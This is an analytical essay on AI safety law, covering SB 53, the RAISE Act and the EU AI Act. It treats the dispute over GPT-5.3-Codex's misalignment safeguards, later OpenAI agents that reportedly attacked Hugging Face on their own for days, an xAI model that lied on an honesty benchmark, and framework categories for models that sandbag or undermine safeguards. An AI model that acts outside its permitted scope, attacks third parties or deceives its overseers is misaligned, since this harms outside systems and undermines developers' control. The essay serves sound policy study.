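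*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises developers to check whether they can build on their existing governance and risk practices. A company that uses one framework in both New York and California saves work, but a single lapse could then lead to a penalty in each state.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. It treated the model as High because it could not rule that out.

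OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as having High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have security controls and safeguards against misuse. For "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research, so these safeguards address risks from OpenAI's own use of the model rather than from hackers.

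The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without those misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that the safeguards were required only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to operate independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

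The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI needed better safeguards, and less about what it had in place. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact. The system card acknowledges that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

### What the clause means

The Preparedness Framework lists each capability level in a table, with one column for the associated risk and another for the safeguards. According to the risk column, a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment but doesn't mention autonomy.

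In the system card, OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

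OpenAI's reading has some support in the document. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it. Under the framework, OpenAI also chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could occur in a given deployment. If a model cannot work alone for long enough to escape its controls, this safeguard may have nothing to prevent.

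The critics have the better textual argument, though. Where OpenAI wanted conditions on the other safeguards in the same cell, it wrote them in, such as "for external deployment". A later table in the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. Under that design, OpenAI must still write the safeguards report when a model has weak autonomy, and can cite that weakness in the report as evidence.

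Another entry, on long-range autonomy itself, requires a misalignment safeguards report for a model with High capability in any tracked category. Critics can read this as covering every High model, but OpenAI can reply that it applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

Before the dispute, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the prominent place that the new version gave to misalignment during internal deployment, but found the safeguards so loosely specified that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The first point supports the critics on what the clause covers, and the second supports OpenAI on how much it requires.

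SB 53 gives courts no rule for interpreting unclear wording in a framework. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, which here would be OpenAI. When a penalty is at stake, they often interpret unclear wording in the defendant's favor. OpenAI could not easily claim that it lacked fair notice, since it chose the words.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

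If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a serious harm, such as a major cyberattack. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluation or threshold for this ability. It relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, which measures how well models complete command-line tasks, and on expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group.

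Some results in the same system card suggest more autonomy than OpenAI conceded. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

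Other results favour OpenAI. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular that requires planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. It also failed OpenAI's scenario on evading detection software. OpenAI counted a scenario as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected company, so completing 12 scenarios does not show that the model could run a real attack without help.

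OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it took the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. This inconsistency is not clearly a breach, because the framework lets OpenAI weigh all the evidence about a threshold and does not specify how to resolve doubt.

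The next table separates the question of wording from that of measurement. It assumes that OpenAI lacked adequate misalignment safeguards, as its system card suggests.

| Meaning of the clause | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had it |
|---|---|---|
| Every High cyber model needs the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| Only a High cyber model with long-range autonomy needs them | No breach | Breach |

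The Attorney General could therefore win on the wording, without any testing. He would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework is the document OpenAI uses to satisfy SB 53, that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, and that treating a model as High has the same consequences as finding that it is High. The system card supports the last point, because OpenAI wrote there that it was activating the safeguards for that level.

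If the state lost the argument over the wording, it would have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex probably had long-range autonomy in February 2026. There was no accepted test for that, so the uncertainty would favour OpenAI.

OpenAI would need to persuade the court to accept its reading and then contest the evidence on autonomy. It could also argue that the framework leaves such findings to "holistic judgment", so the court should ask only whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the evidence properly. If the court agreed, the case would depend on OpenAI's procedure rather than on what the model could do.

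The Attorney General could also allege a misleading statement, since the system card mentions activating the associated safeguards at the start but explains only in a later section which ones OpenAI thought unnecessary. This claim looks weaker because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the same document and could invoke the good-faith exception.

### What the Attorney General has done since

In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may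 mean the company has*).

The interpretation that OpenAI adopted in February could now count against the company. If a model needs the safeguards when it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the July attack is strong evidence that OpenAI needed them by then. The attack proves little about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older and weaker model.

Several experts thought the July models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston conceded that it was unclear whether the flaws in the July attack met that description. A model can also reach it by planning and executing a novel attack on a hardened target from only a general goal, which fits the July attack better. Nolan's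 article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, but if OpenAI uses this framework for SB 53, California has been able to penalise breaches of it since January.

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

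The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

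Claims of that kind don't depend on what "in conjunction with" means. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so the state can argue that OpenAI's test environment was dangerous without proving that OpenAI broke its own framework. OpenAI can answer that these general laws never specified how to isolate a test. No court has ruled on the February dispute, and other developers still don't know how a judge would read an unclear framework.

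### When a change is learning and when it is relaxation

OpenAI might have avoided the dispute, without changing the model or its safeguards, by adding the autonomy condition to its framework on 4 February and releasing the model on the 5th. It would then have had until 6 March to publish the new version with a justification. A court might not recognise a change before publication, because the law requires developers to comply with a published framework, but OpenAI could have met that objection by publishing on the 4th.

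Some changes of this kind are legitimate. Suppose our provider raises its limit from eight break-ins to twelve because it discovers that four of its fifty networks have a trivial flaw that any model can exploit. The old scores overstated the danger by up to four networks, so the provider accepts no more risk than before. If it instead raises the limit because a competitor has released a model that scores twelve, it is accepting more risk from its own model without having learned anything new about it. That relaxes the safety requirement, although it may still be defensible if the competitor's model already gives attackers most of what they need.

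OpenAI's framework sets conditions for that second case. The company may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the reduction, and remain more protective than the other developer. Setting these conditions in advance makes a later reduction easier to judge, even though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

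Anthropic's change in February 2026 is harder to classify. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and the matching safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, gives the reasons. The Midas Project is a party to the dispute with OpenAI and a critic of all these companies.

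Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. If crossing a threshold would be commercially devastating, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to conclude that a model has not crossed it. But this is not by itself a reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic could have given the decision to outside evaluators, who would have felt less of that pressure.

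Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave TIME a different reason, which was that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". That is a reason for relaxation, because it concerns the burden of keeping the promise and not the danger of the models. The change may still have been right. If rivals would build an equally dangerous model a few months later, a pause by one company might reduce total risk very little and weaken a developer that takes safety seriously. But every developer can make the same argument, and each one that acts on it gives the others another reason to do so. A pledge to pause is also most valuable when pausing is hard, and Anthropic could have foreseen the competition when it made the promise.

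Anthropic may not have been legally required to justify the change. According to Gallagher, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She describes this document as much thinner, saying it lists tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If only that document counts under SB 53, the pledge to pause was never legally binding in California, and the 30-day rule did not apply when Anthropic dropped it.

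### How much a rewritable duty binds

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping control of their frameworks. They know their models best, and a test or safeguard can become outdated within months. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define optimal standards, which makes SB 53's lack of prescription a strength. OpenAI's 2025 revision shows why a company might need to make changes. It moved nuclear risks to a lower category, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, and added categories for models that underperform on purpose or undermine their safeguards. A law that froze the previous version would have delayed these additions as well as the nuclear change.

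Stricter rules on revision could also make frameworks worse. If a company cannot withdraw a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Anthropic may already be doing this, since its detailed promises are in the one of its two documents that it treats as voluntary. Even SB 53's lenient terms seem likely to encourage companies to promise less, because they penalise developers for breaking commitments but not for failing to make them.

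The critics reply that a duty does little to bind a company that can rewrite it. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors who fund training runs costing billions of dollars will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Gallagher compares the arrangement with financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, a federal regulator oversees the board, and listed companies may not write the rules themselves.

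A precise number in a framework does not solve this problem. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, and argued that the rule did not apply to such models. SB 53 was not yet in force. If the same thing happened today, the Attorney General could fairly easily prove that the model exceeded the limit, but would still have to prove that the rule covered coding models. xAI could also avoid a similar case in future by adding an exception to the rule before releasing the model.

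The penalties add little pressure to comply. Gallagher puts Anthropic's yearly revenue at almost $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the maximum penalty for one violation equaled about 26 minutes of revenue. A court that counted each day as a separate violation could impose far more, but a company that expects a month's delay to cost over a billion dollars might still prefer to pay.

SB 53 does constrain developers that change their frameworks, so the critics would go too far if they meant that it changes nothing. A developer that breaches its framework by releasing a model remains liable even if it rewrites the framework afterwards. If it rewrites the framework before the release, it has to publish its reasons. If OpenAI had published an autonomy condition before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Encode and the Midas Project could have criticized it as a relaxation, and employees could have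 objected before the release. However, SB 53 gives nobody the power to reject such a change, whereas the EU's code at least requires its signatories to keep their frameworks up to the state of the art.

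## Which version of a standard applies, and to which version of a model

A finding of compliance applies to one version of a model under one version of a standard. Suppose that in March the provider in the cyber example counted seven break-ins on fifty simulated networks and concluded that its model met an outside specification. By December, the provider has retrained the model, and the committee that writes the specification has published a new edition with harder networks. Whether the March finding still holds depends on what changed in the model and the specification.

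| | Model unchanged | Model changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard unchanged** | Survives, unless it expires or new evidence contradicts it | Survives if the original assessment covered the change |
| **Standard changed** | Survives if the law still accepts the old edition | The provider has to reassess whatever the change affects, under an edition the law accepts at that time |

If the model and the test change at once, the results are also hard to interpret. Suppose the new model breaks into twelve of the new networks. It may be more dangerous than the old one, or the new test may be better at drawing out what a model can do. The provider can find out by running the old model on the new networks too. If the old model breaks into eleven, most of the increase comes from the test, and the March finding probably understated the old model's abilities.

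A finding can also lapse when nothing has changed. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, an outside assessor's certificate for a high-risk system lasts at most four years in listed areas such as biometrics, and at most five years for AI in regulated products. The assessor can renew it after a reassessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that most providers in the listed areas will check their own systems. These providers will have no certificate that expires, but they still have to monitor the system for as long as it is in use.

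General-purpose models follow a shorter cycle. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a guide by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes lighter tests at set points during development, a full risk assessment before release, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before each update of the Model Report. For a provider's most capable models, Measure 7.6 of the Code generally requires the Model Report to be updated at least every six months.

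### One dated edition or the latest one

When US federal agencies refer to a standard, they must specify one dated edition. Incorporation by reference lets them give an outside document the force of law without reprinting it, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) this covers only the approved edition and excludes any "future amendments or revisions". FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy* (2025) has the same wording.

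Under the rules on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the agency must also state the document's title, date and edition, and tell readers that it is a requirement and where to get a copy. To adopt a change to the document, the agency must publish a notice, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022). These rules guard against a problem that arose when some agencies at one time enforced newer editions than the ones their regulations cited, so a company could follow the published rule exactly and still face enforcement.

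The main objection to dynamic references is that they hand lawmaking to private bodies. If a statute required AI developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001 "as amended", the members of ISO and IEC could create a new legal duty by voting for a new edition, without legislators reviewing it. Some of the experts who draft such standards work for companies that would gain from rules their competitors find hard to meet. The US Supreme Court had much the same worry in Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), when it called letting coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

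The objection is weaker when a public agency writes the document or when following it is optional. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow the most recent version of a NIST document on generative AI. NIST is a government agency, and a company that chooses not to follow a new version loses a possible defence but doesn't break any rule.

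A law that cites a fixed edition of a standard becomes outdated as the standard changes. US workplace rules on flammable liquids are still based largely on a fire-safety standard from 1969. OSHA, the agency that enforces them, deals with this by not penalising employers for following a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. In AI the problem would appear much sooner. OpenAI created the SWE-bench Verified test in 2024 and gave up on it in February 2026, but a law that named the test in 2024 would still require it.

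OSHA's practice seems a sensible model for AI rules, because it lets careful companies follow a newer edition of a standard before the law adopts it. But somebody has to decide whether the newer edition protects people as well as the older one. That is fairly easy to judge for the wall thickness of a storage tank, but much harder for two cyber capability tests that use different networks.

### How the EU replaces a cited standard

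In the EU, a citation in the Official Journal names a dated edition of a standard, so a new edition has no legal effect until the Commission has assessed and cited it. The Commission then normally withdraws the old citation from a later date. Until that date, a company can follow either edition and benefit from the presumption of conformity. The Commission sets the length of this coexistence period case by case, and a year or more is common.

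Suppose the Commission cites a second edition of EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on 1 June 2028 and withdraws the first from 1 December 2029. The hiring company from the earlier example has eighteen months to rewrite its procedures. If it keeps the old ones after that, it loses the presumption of conformity. It doesn't automatically break the law, because Article 17 of the AI Act has not changed, but it would have to prove to an authority that its procedures are still good enough. That may be difficult if the committee revised the standard because of a known fault.

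For ordinary products, it matters when the manufacturer supplies each unit. A toaster sold before the old edition of a standard is withdrawn keeps the benefit of that edition, but an identical one that leaves the factory later does not. With hosted software, every customer uses the same running copy, so it is much less clear what would count as a later unit.

Coexistence works well if revisions are rare, but CEN and CENELEC intend to start on second versions of some AI standards as soon as they publish the first. If they published a new edition every 12 months and each old one stayed valid for 18 months after its replacement, every edition would be valid for 30 months. Companies could always choose between at least two editions, and half the time among three. Two competitors could run different tests, get different results and both have the presumption, while the public would be relying on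 the weakest edition still valid. A shorter overlap would reduce this choice but force small companies to rewrite their procedures nearly every year. Fewer, larger revisions would probably be better for both companies and the public, unless a fault is dangerous enough for the Commission to withdraw an edition at once.

### Launching before or after the deadline

Article 111(2) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, covers high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, such a system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act's prohibitions apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

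The exemption protects a "type and model" of system. Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same design without certification, as long as the design "remains unchanged". The article refers only to significant changes and takes precedence over the recital, so a provider that fixes a typo on a menu should keep its exemption.

The Act does not define a significant change, but one of its original recitals treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition fits exempt systems badly because they never had an initial conformity assessment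 in which a change could have been foreseen or planned.

Suppose two companies sell identical software that ranks job applicants. One makes its first sale on 15 November 2027, before the duties begin on 2 December 2027, and the other on 15 January 2028. In June 2028 both fine-tune their software by training it further on new data.

| Event | First sale in November 2027 | First sale in January 2028 |
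|---|---|---|
| Launch | Exempt from the high-risk duties | Must meet the duties before the sale |
| A new customer buys the unchanged software in March 2028 | Still exempt | The original assessment covers the sale |
| Fine-tuning teaches the software to read a new CV format | Probably still exempt | Probably no new assessment |
| Fine-tuning on past hiring decisions changes the rankings | The exemption ends and all the duties apply | New assessment, unless the original one planned for the change |

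The last two rows differ in degree. Fine-tuning for a new file format could also change the rankings a little, since training on one task often affects others. Each company could measure the effect by ranking the same 10,000 test applications before and after its update. If 20 applicants move on or off the shortlist, the change is probably minor. If 1,500 do, it is hard to dispute that the change is significant. The Act sets no threshold, so a company that finds 200 such applicants would have to justify its own classification of the change.

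Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them at the initial assessment. This gives the company that launched in January one advantage in June, because its assessment could have described yearly fine-tuning on customers' data, with a limit on how far error rates may rise, while the November company has no assessment in which to include such a plan. If a customer does the fine-tuning instead, the customer may become the legal provider, with the provider's duties.

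There is a good case for some exemption of this kind, because without it companies would have to rebuild or withdraw products that were lawful when sold, and their customers would lose software they depend on. But the protection given to applicants ranked in 2029 will depend on the software's launch date, which they know nothing about. The clause also discourages repairs. If the November company discovers that its software ranks older applicants too low, correcting the fault properly could end the exemption, so the company has a reason to wait. EU discrimination and data protection law still apply, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

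Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies planning an early launch that a later significant change in design will bring the system within the Act. The exemption for early launches may therefore not last long for software that providers retrain every few months, so it is more useful to companies whose products hardly change.

### Systems that change without an update

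The rules on modification depend on an event, such as an update. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding but influential handbook on EU product law, treats changed software as a new product if three conditions hold. The update must alter the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate. It must also change the hazard or increase the risk, and the modified product must be made available on the market.

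Nannini and colleagues argue that this test works for separate software patches but fails for AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with other software. Suppose an agent reads CVs, ranks candidates, arranges interviews and remembers earlier sessions. After six months, its memory contains many decisions by a manager who rarely interviews people with career breaks, and the agent now ranks such people lower. Nobody has retrained the model or released an update, yet applicants face a different system from the one the provider assessed. It is unclear whether anybody has made a modified product available, as the Blue Guide requires.

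According to the paper, choosing tools from a documented list, learning within a session and looking up documents are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. Further training on customer data may be a substantial modification if the provider left it out of the original assessment. The hardest case is behaviour nobody anticipated, such as an unplanned combination of tools or a memory that gradually shifts the agent's decisions.

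A provider can't rule out such behaviour by testing everything, because an agent that can pick any of k tools at each of n steps has kⁿ possible sequences. With 10 tools and 6 steps that is a million, and one more tool raises it to about 1.77 million. Testers can sample the likely and dangerous sequences, so the number alone doesn't make assessment impossible. But some agents also find new tools while running. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, and a provider can't make one in advance with a supplier that its agent has yet to find.

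Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot lawfully put a high-risk agent on the EU market if it cannot trace how the agent's behaviour drifts. When they wrote in April 2026, the duties were due to begin that August, but for recruitment agents the conclusion now takes effect in December 2027. The conclusion seems right for agents whose memory can change decisions about people. Their broader complaint, that product law treats a product as unchanged after its sale, is only partly true of the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", and the Act accepts changes that a provider planned. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that its definition of substantial modification partly addresses the problem.

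In practice, it is difficult to set limits on the drift and notice when the agent exceeds them. The paper recommends that providers regularly save copies of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess the agent when the difference passes a set threshold.

Such a threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose that at its assessment the agent shortlisted 20% of applicants with career breaks. If 400 such applicants apply the following month, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. A rate of 18% could easily be due to chance, but the provider should investigate a rate of 14%, which is three standard errors below the baseline. The applicants that month may also have been weaker, so the provider should run the saved copies on the same applications.

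### When a new version is "similarly safe"

Developers of general-purpose models release new versions so often that a full assessment of each would be very expensive. The safety chapter of the EU's code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), therefore requires less work if a new version resembles one the provider has already assessed. For a "similarly safe or safer" model, for example, providers don't need to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of the Model Report.

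The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". It must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the model's design and abilities, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three criteria for each risk. The provider must foresee no materially different way the harm could happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And the provider must know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

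The benchmark criterion needs that margin of error. If two models are equally capable, the new one has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, and only about a one in a thousand chance of scoring higher on none of ten independent benchmarks.

A generous margin creates the opposite problem, because a provider that took it seriously would often end up doing the full assessment. The Code expects providers to add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. Suppose the old and new models each break into seven networks, in separate samples of fifty. Each score has a standard uncertainty of about 2.45, so the standard uncertainty of their difference is √2 × 2.45, or about 3.5. At 95% confidence, the provider can rule out only an increase of more than 1.64 × 3.5, or nearly six networks. Equal scores are therefore compatible with a new model that breaks into almost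 twice as many. Running both models on the same networks would reduce the error, but a short benchmark may still be too crude for this purpose.

Risk could also build up gradually if each version only had to resemble the one before. The Code seems to prevent this because a reference model must have completed the full assessment itself, so a model that skipped parts of it as "similarly safe" cannot serve as one. Models from before July 2025 are exempt from this condition, but they are too weak to be useful comparisons for the newest models.

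If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers find that its tests missed an ability to plan attacks, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. This is fair to a provider that relied in good faith on a test everybody accepted, but it also leaves a possibly dangerous model on the market for half a year with a reduced assessment. Six months seems too long if the new evidence concerns a serious risk and the missing evaluations take about 20 business days, the period the Code considers appropriate for most of them.

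In a risk assessment, the definition of "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few safeguards, while in a comparison it covers a single version. Providers also have to test the model with different tools and amounts of computation, and to match the software in which they expect people to use it. This matters because a model can become more capable while its parameters stay the same, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when testers let it reason for longer. If computation becomes cheaper, customers may start using a setting that was too expensive for the original testers.

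The Code will also need new versions. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years. They named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. All three had more capable successors well before a two-year review would have been due.

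### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for future changes together with the original product. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems, and when a change still needs a new application.

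Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans of adults. Its plan might allow yearly retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as the software still finds at least 92% of strokes in a separate test set. Extending the software to children would be outside the plan, because the company validated it only for adults.

The FDA's approach resembles the AI Act's rule on planned changes, except that the FDA reviews the plan beforehand. Under the AI Act, a recruitment company that assesses its own software also approves its own plan, and an authority may disagree years later. Advance review gives a company more certainty, but the company has to wait for the regulator and reveal what it intends to do.

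The stroke software has one task, and doctors can establish whether each patient in the test set really had a stroke. A general-purpose model has neither advantage, so a plan for one would have to cover a narrower kind of change. More computation at run time is a plausible candidate. Suppose the provider in the cyber example finds that break-ins rise by b networks each time it doubles the computation. Starting from seven, with a working limit of eight, it could allow an increase by a factor of

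2^((8 − 7) / b).

The provider could double the computation if b is 1 and quadruple it if b is 0.5, but could add only about 41% if b is 2. It would therefore have to know b quite accurately, and to know that the relationship doesn't suddenly become steeper above the range it tested. It would also need a test precise enough to detect a difference of one network, and a test on fifty networks isn't that precise.

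New tools are harder to approve in advance, because a model with a mediocre score may do much better with one good hacking tool. A plan could permit tools from a list that the provider has tested in combination, but customers often connect their own. A regulator would have to know which tools customers connect, or require the provider to block any that aren't on the list.

Retraining is the hardest case because it can change many abilities at once. Before approving it, a regulator would need evidence from earlier models that a given kind and amount of training changes dangerous abilities by a predictable amount, and evidence that the safeguards still work afterwards. It would also need tests sensitive enough to show if either prediction is wrong. Developers use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to factors such as its size and amount of training, but a good prediction of average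 performance can miss the one new skill that makes a cyberattack possible. Until researchers can predict such skills, a plan for retraining could reasonably cover the choice of data and the tests to run, with the provider testing each new version in full before release.

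## What an auditor can certify when the criteria are unsettled

A regulator that approves changes to a model in advance needs staff who can judge those changes, and most governments struggle to hire enough people who can. Many therefore want independent auditors to do part of the checking. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But auditors compare what a company does with a set of criteria, and nobody has settled the criteria for advanced AI.

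### Suitable criteria

Accountants faced this problem before AI developers did, when companies began asking them to check things other than financial accounts, such as emissions reports. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work, an auditor can accept a job only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are "reliable" if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results.

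The table tests two promises that the provider in the cyber example might make in its safety framework. The vague one is "We will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a model with high cyber capability." The precise one is "We will not release a model that breaks into more than eight of our fifty simulated networks."

| Criteria must be | Meaning | Vague promise | Precise promise |
|---|---|---|---|
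| Relevant | They help readers make decisions | Yes, it concerns the real danger | Partly, since real networks may differ from simulated ones |
| Complete | They omit nothing that could change a reader's decision | No, it leaves out the company's own use of the model | No, it leaves out safeguards and internal use |
| Reliable | Different auditors get similar results | No | Yes, if the framework also fixes the tools and the number of attempts |
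| Neutral | They are free from bias | Doubtful, because the company decides later what is "appropriate" | Doubtful, because the company chose the networks and the limit |
| Understandable | Readers know what a result means | No | Mostly, but few readers know how hard the networks are |

The vague promise is about the right thing, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether the company kept it. Auditors can check the precise promise in an afternoon, but a model that satisfies it may still be dangerous. Both promises would be better with more detail, such as a list of permitted hacking tools and a rule for internal use. But a company has little reason to add it, because California's SB 53 penalises only broken promises.

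ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body that follows an open process. A company can also write its own, but then the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable, and readers must be able to see them. If only some of the criteria are suitable, the auditor can limit the work to those. Our provider's auditor could certify the number of break-ins and decline to give an opinion on "appropriate safeguards". That would be honest, but customers might assume the certificate covers more than it does, just as some people think a financial audit rules out fraud.

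### Procedure, standard or safety

People who ask for an AI audit may want to know whether the company did what it promised, whether its methods meet someone else's standard, or whether the model is safe. An auditor needs different criteria to answer each question.

| Opinion | Criteria the auditor needs | Evidence from our provider |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its own procedure | The company's framework | Test logs, release checklists, interviews with staff |
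| The procedure meets an outside standard | A standard with requirements for such procedures | The framework itself, compared clause by clause |
| The system is safe | A level of acceptable risk, and tests that measure the risk | Test results, the safeguards, and evidence of how people use the model |

Procedure is the easiest thing for an auditor to give an opinion on, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that even compliance with a procedure can be hard to certify. An auditor could have confirmed, from the minutes for example, that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had considered the evidence on autonomy. But to certify that OpenAI had followed its framework, the auditor would have had to settle the disputed meaning of the safeguards clause, which auditors have no authority to do. At best, the auditor could have reported the result under each reading.

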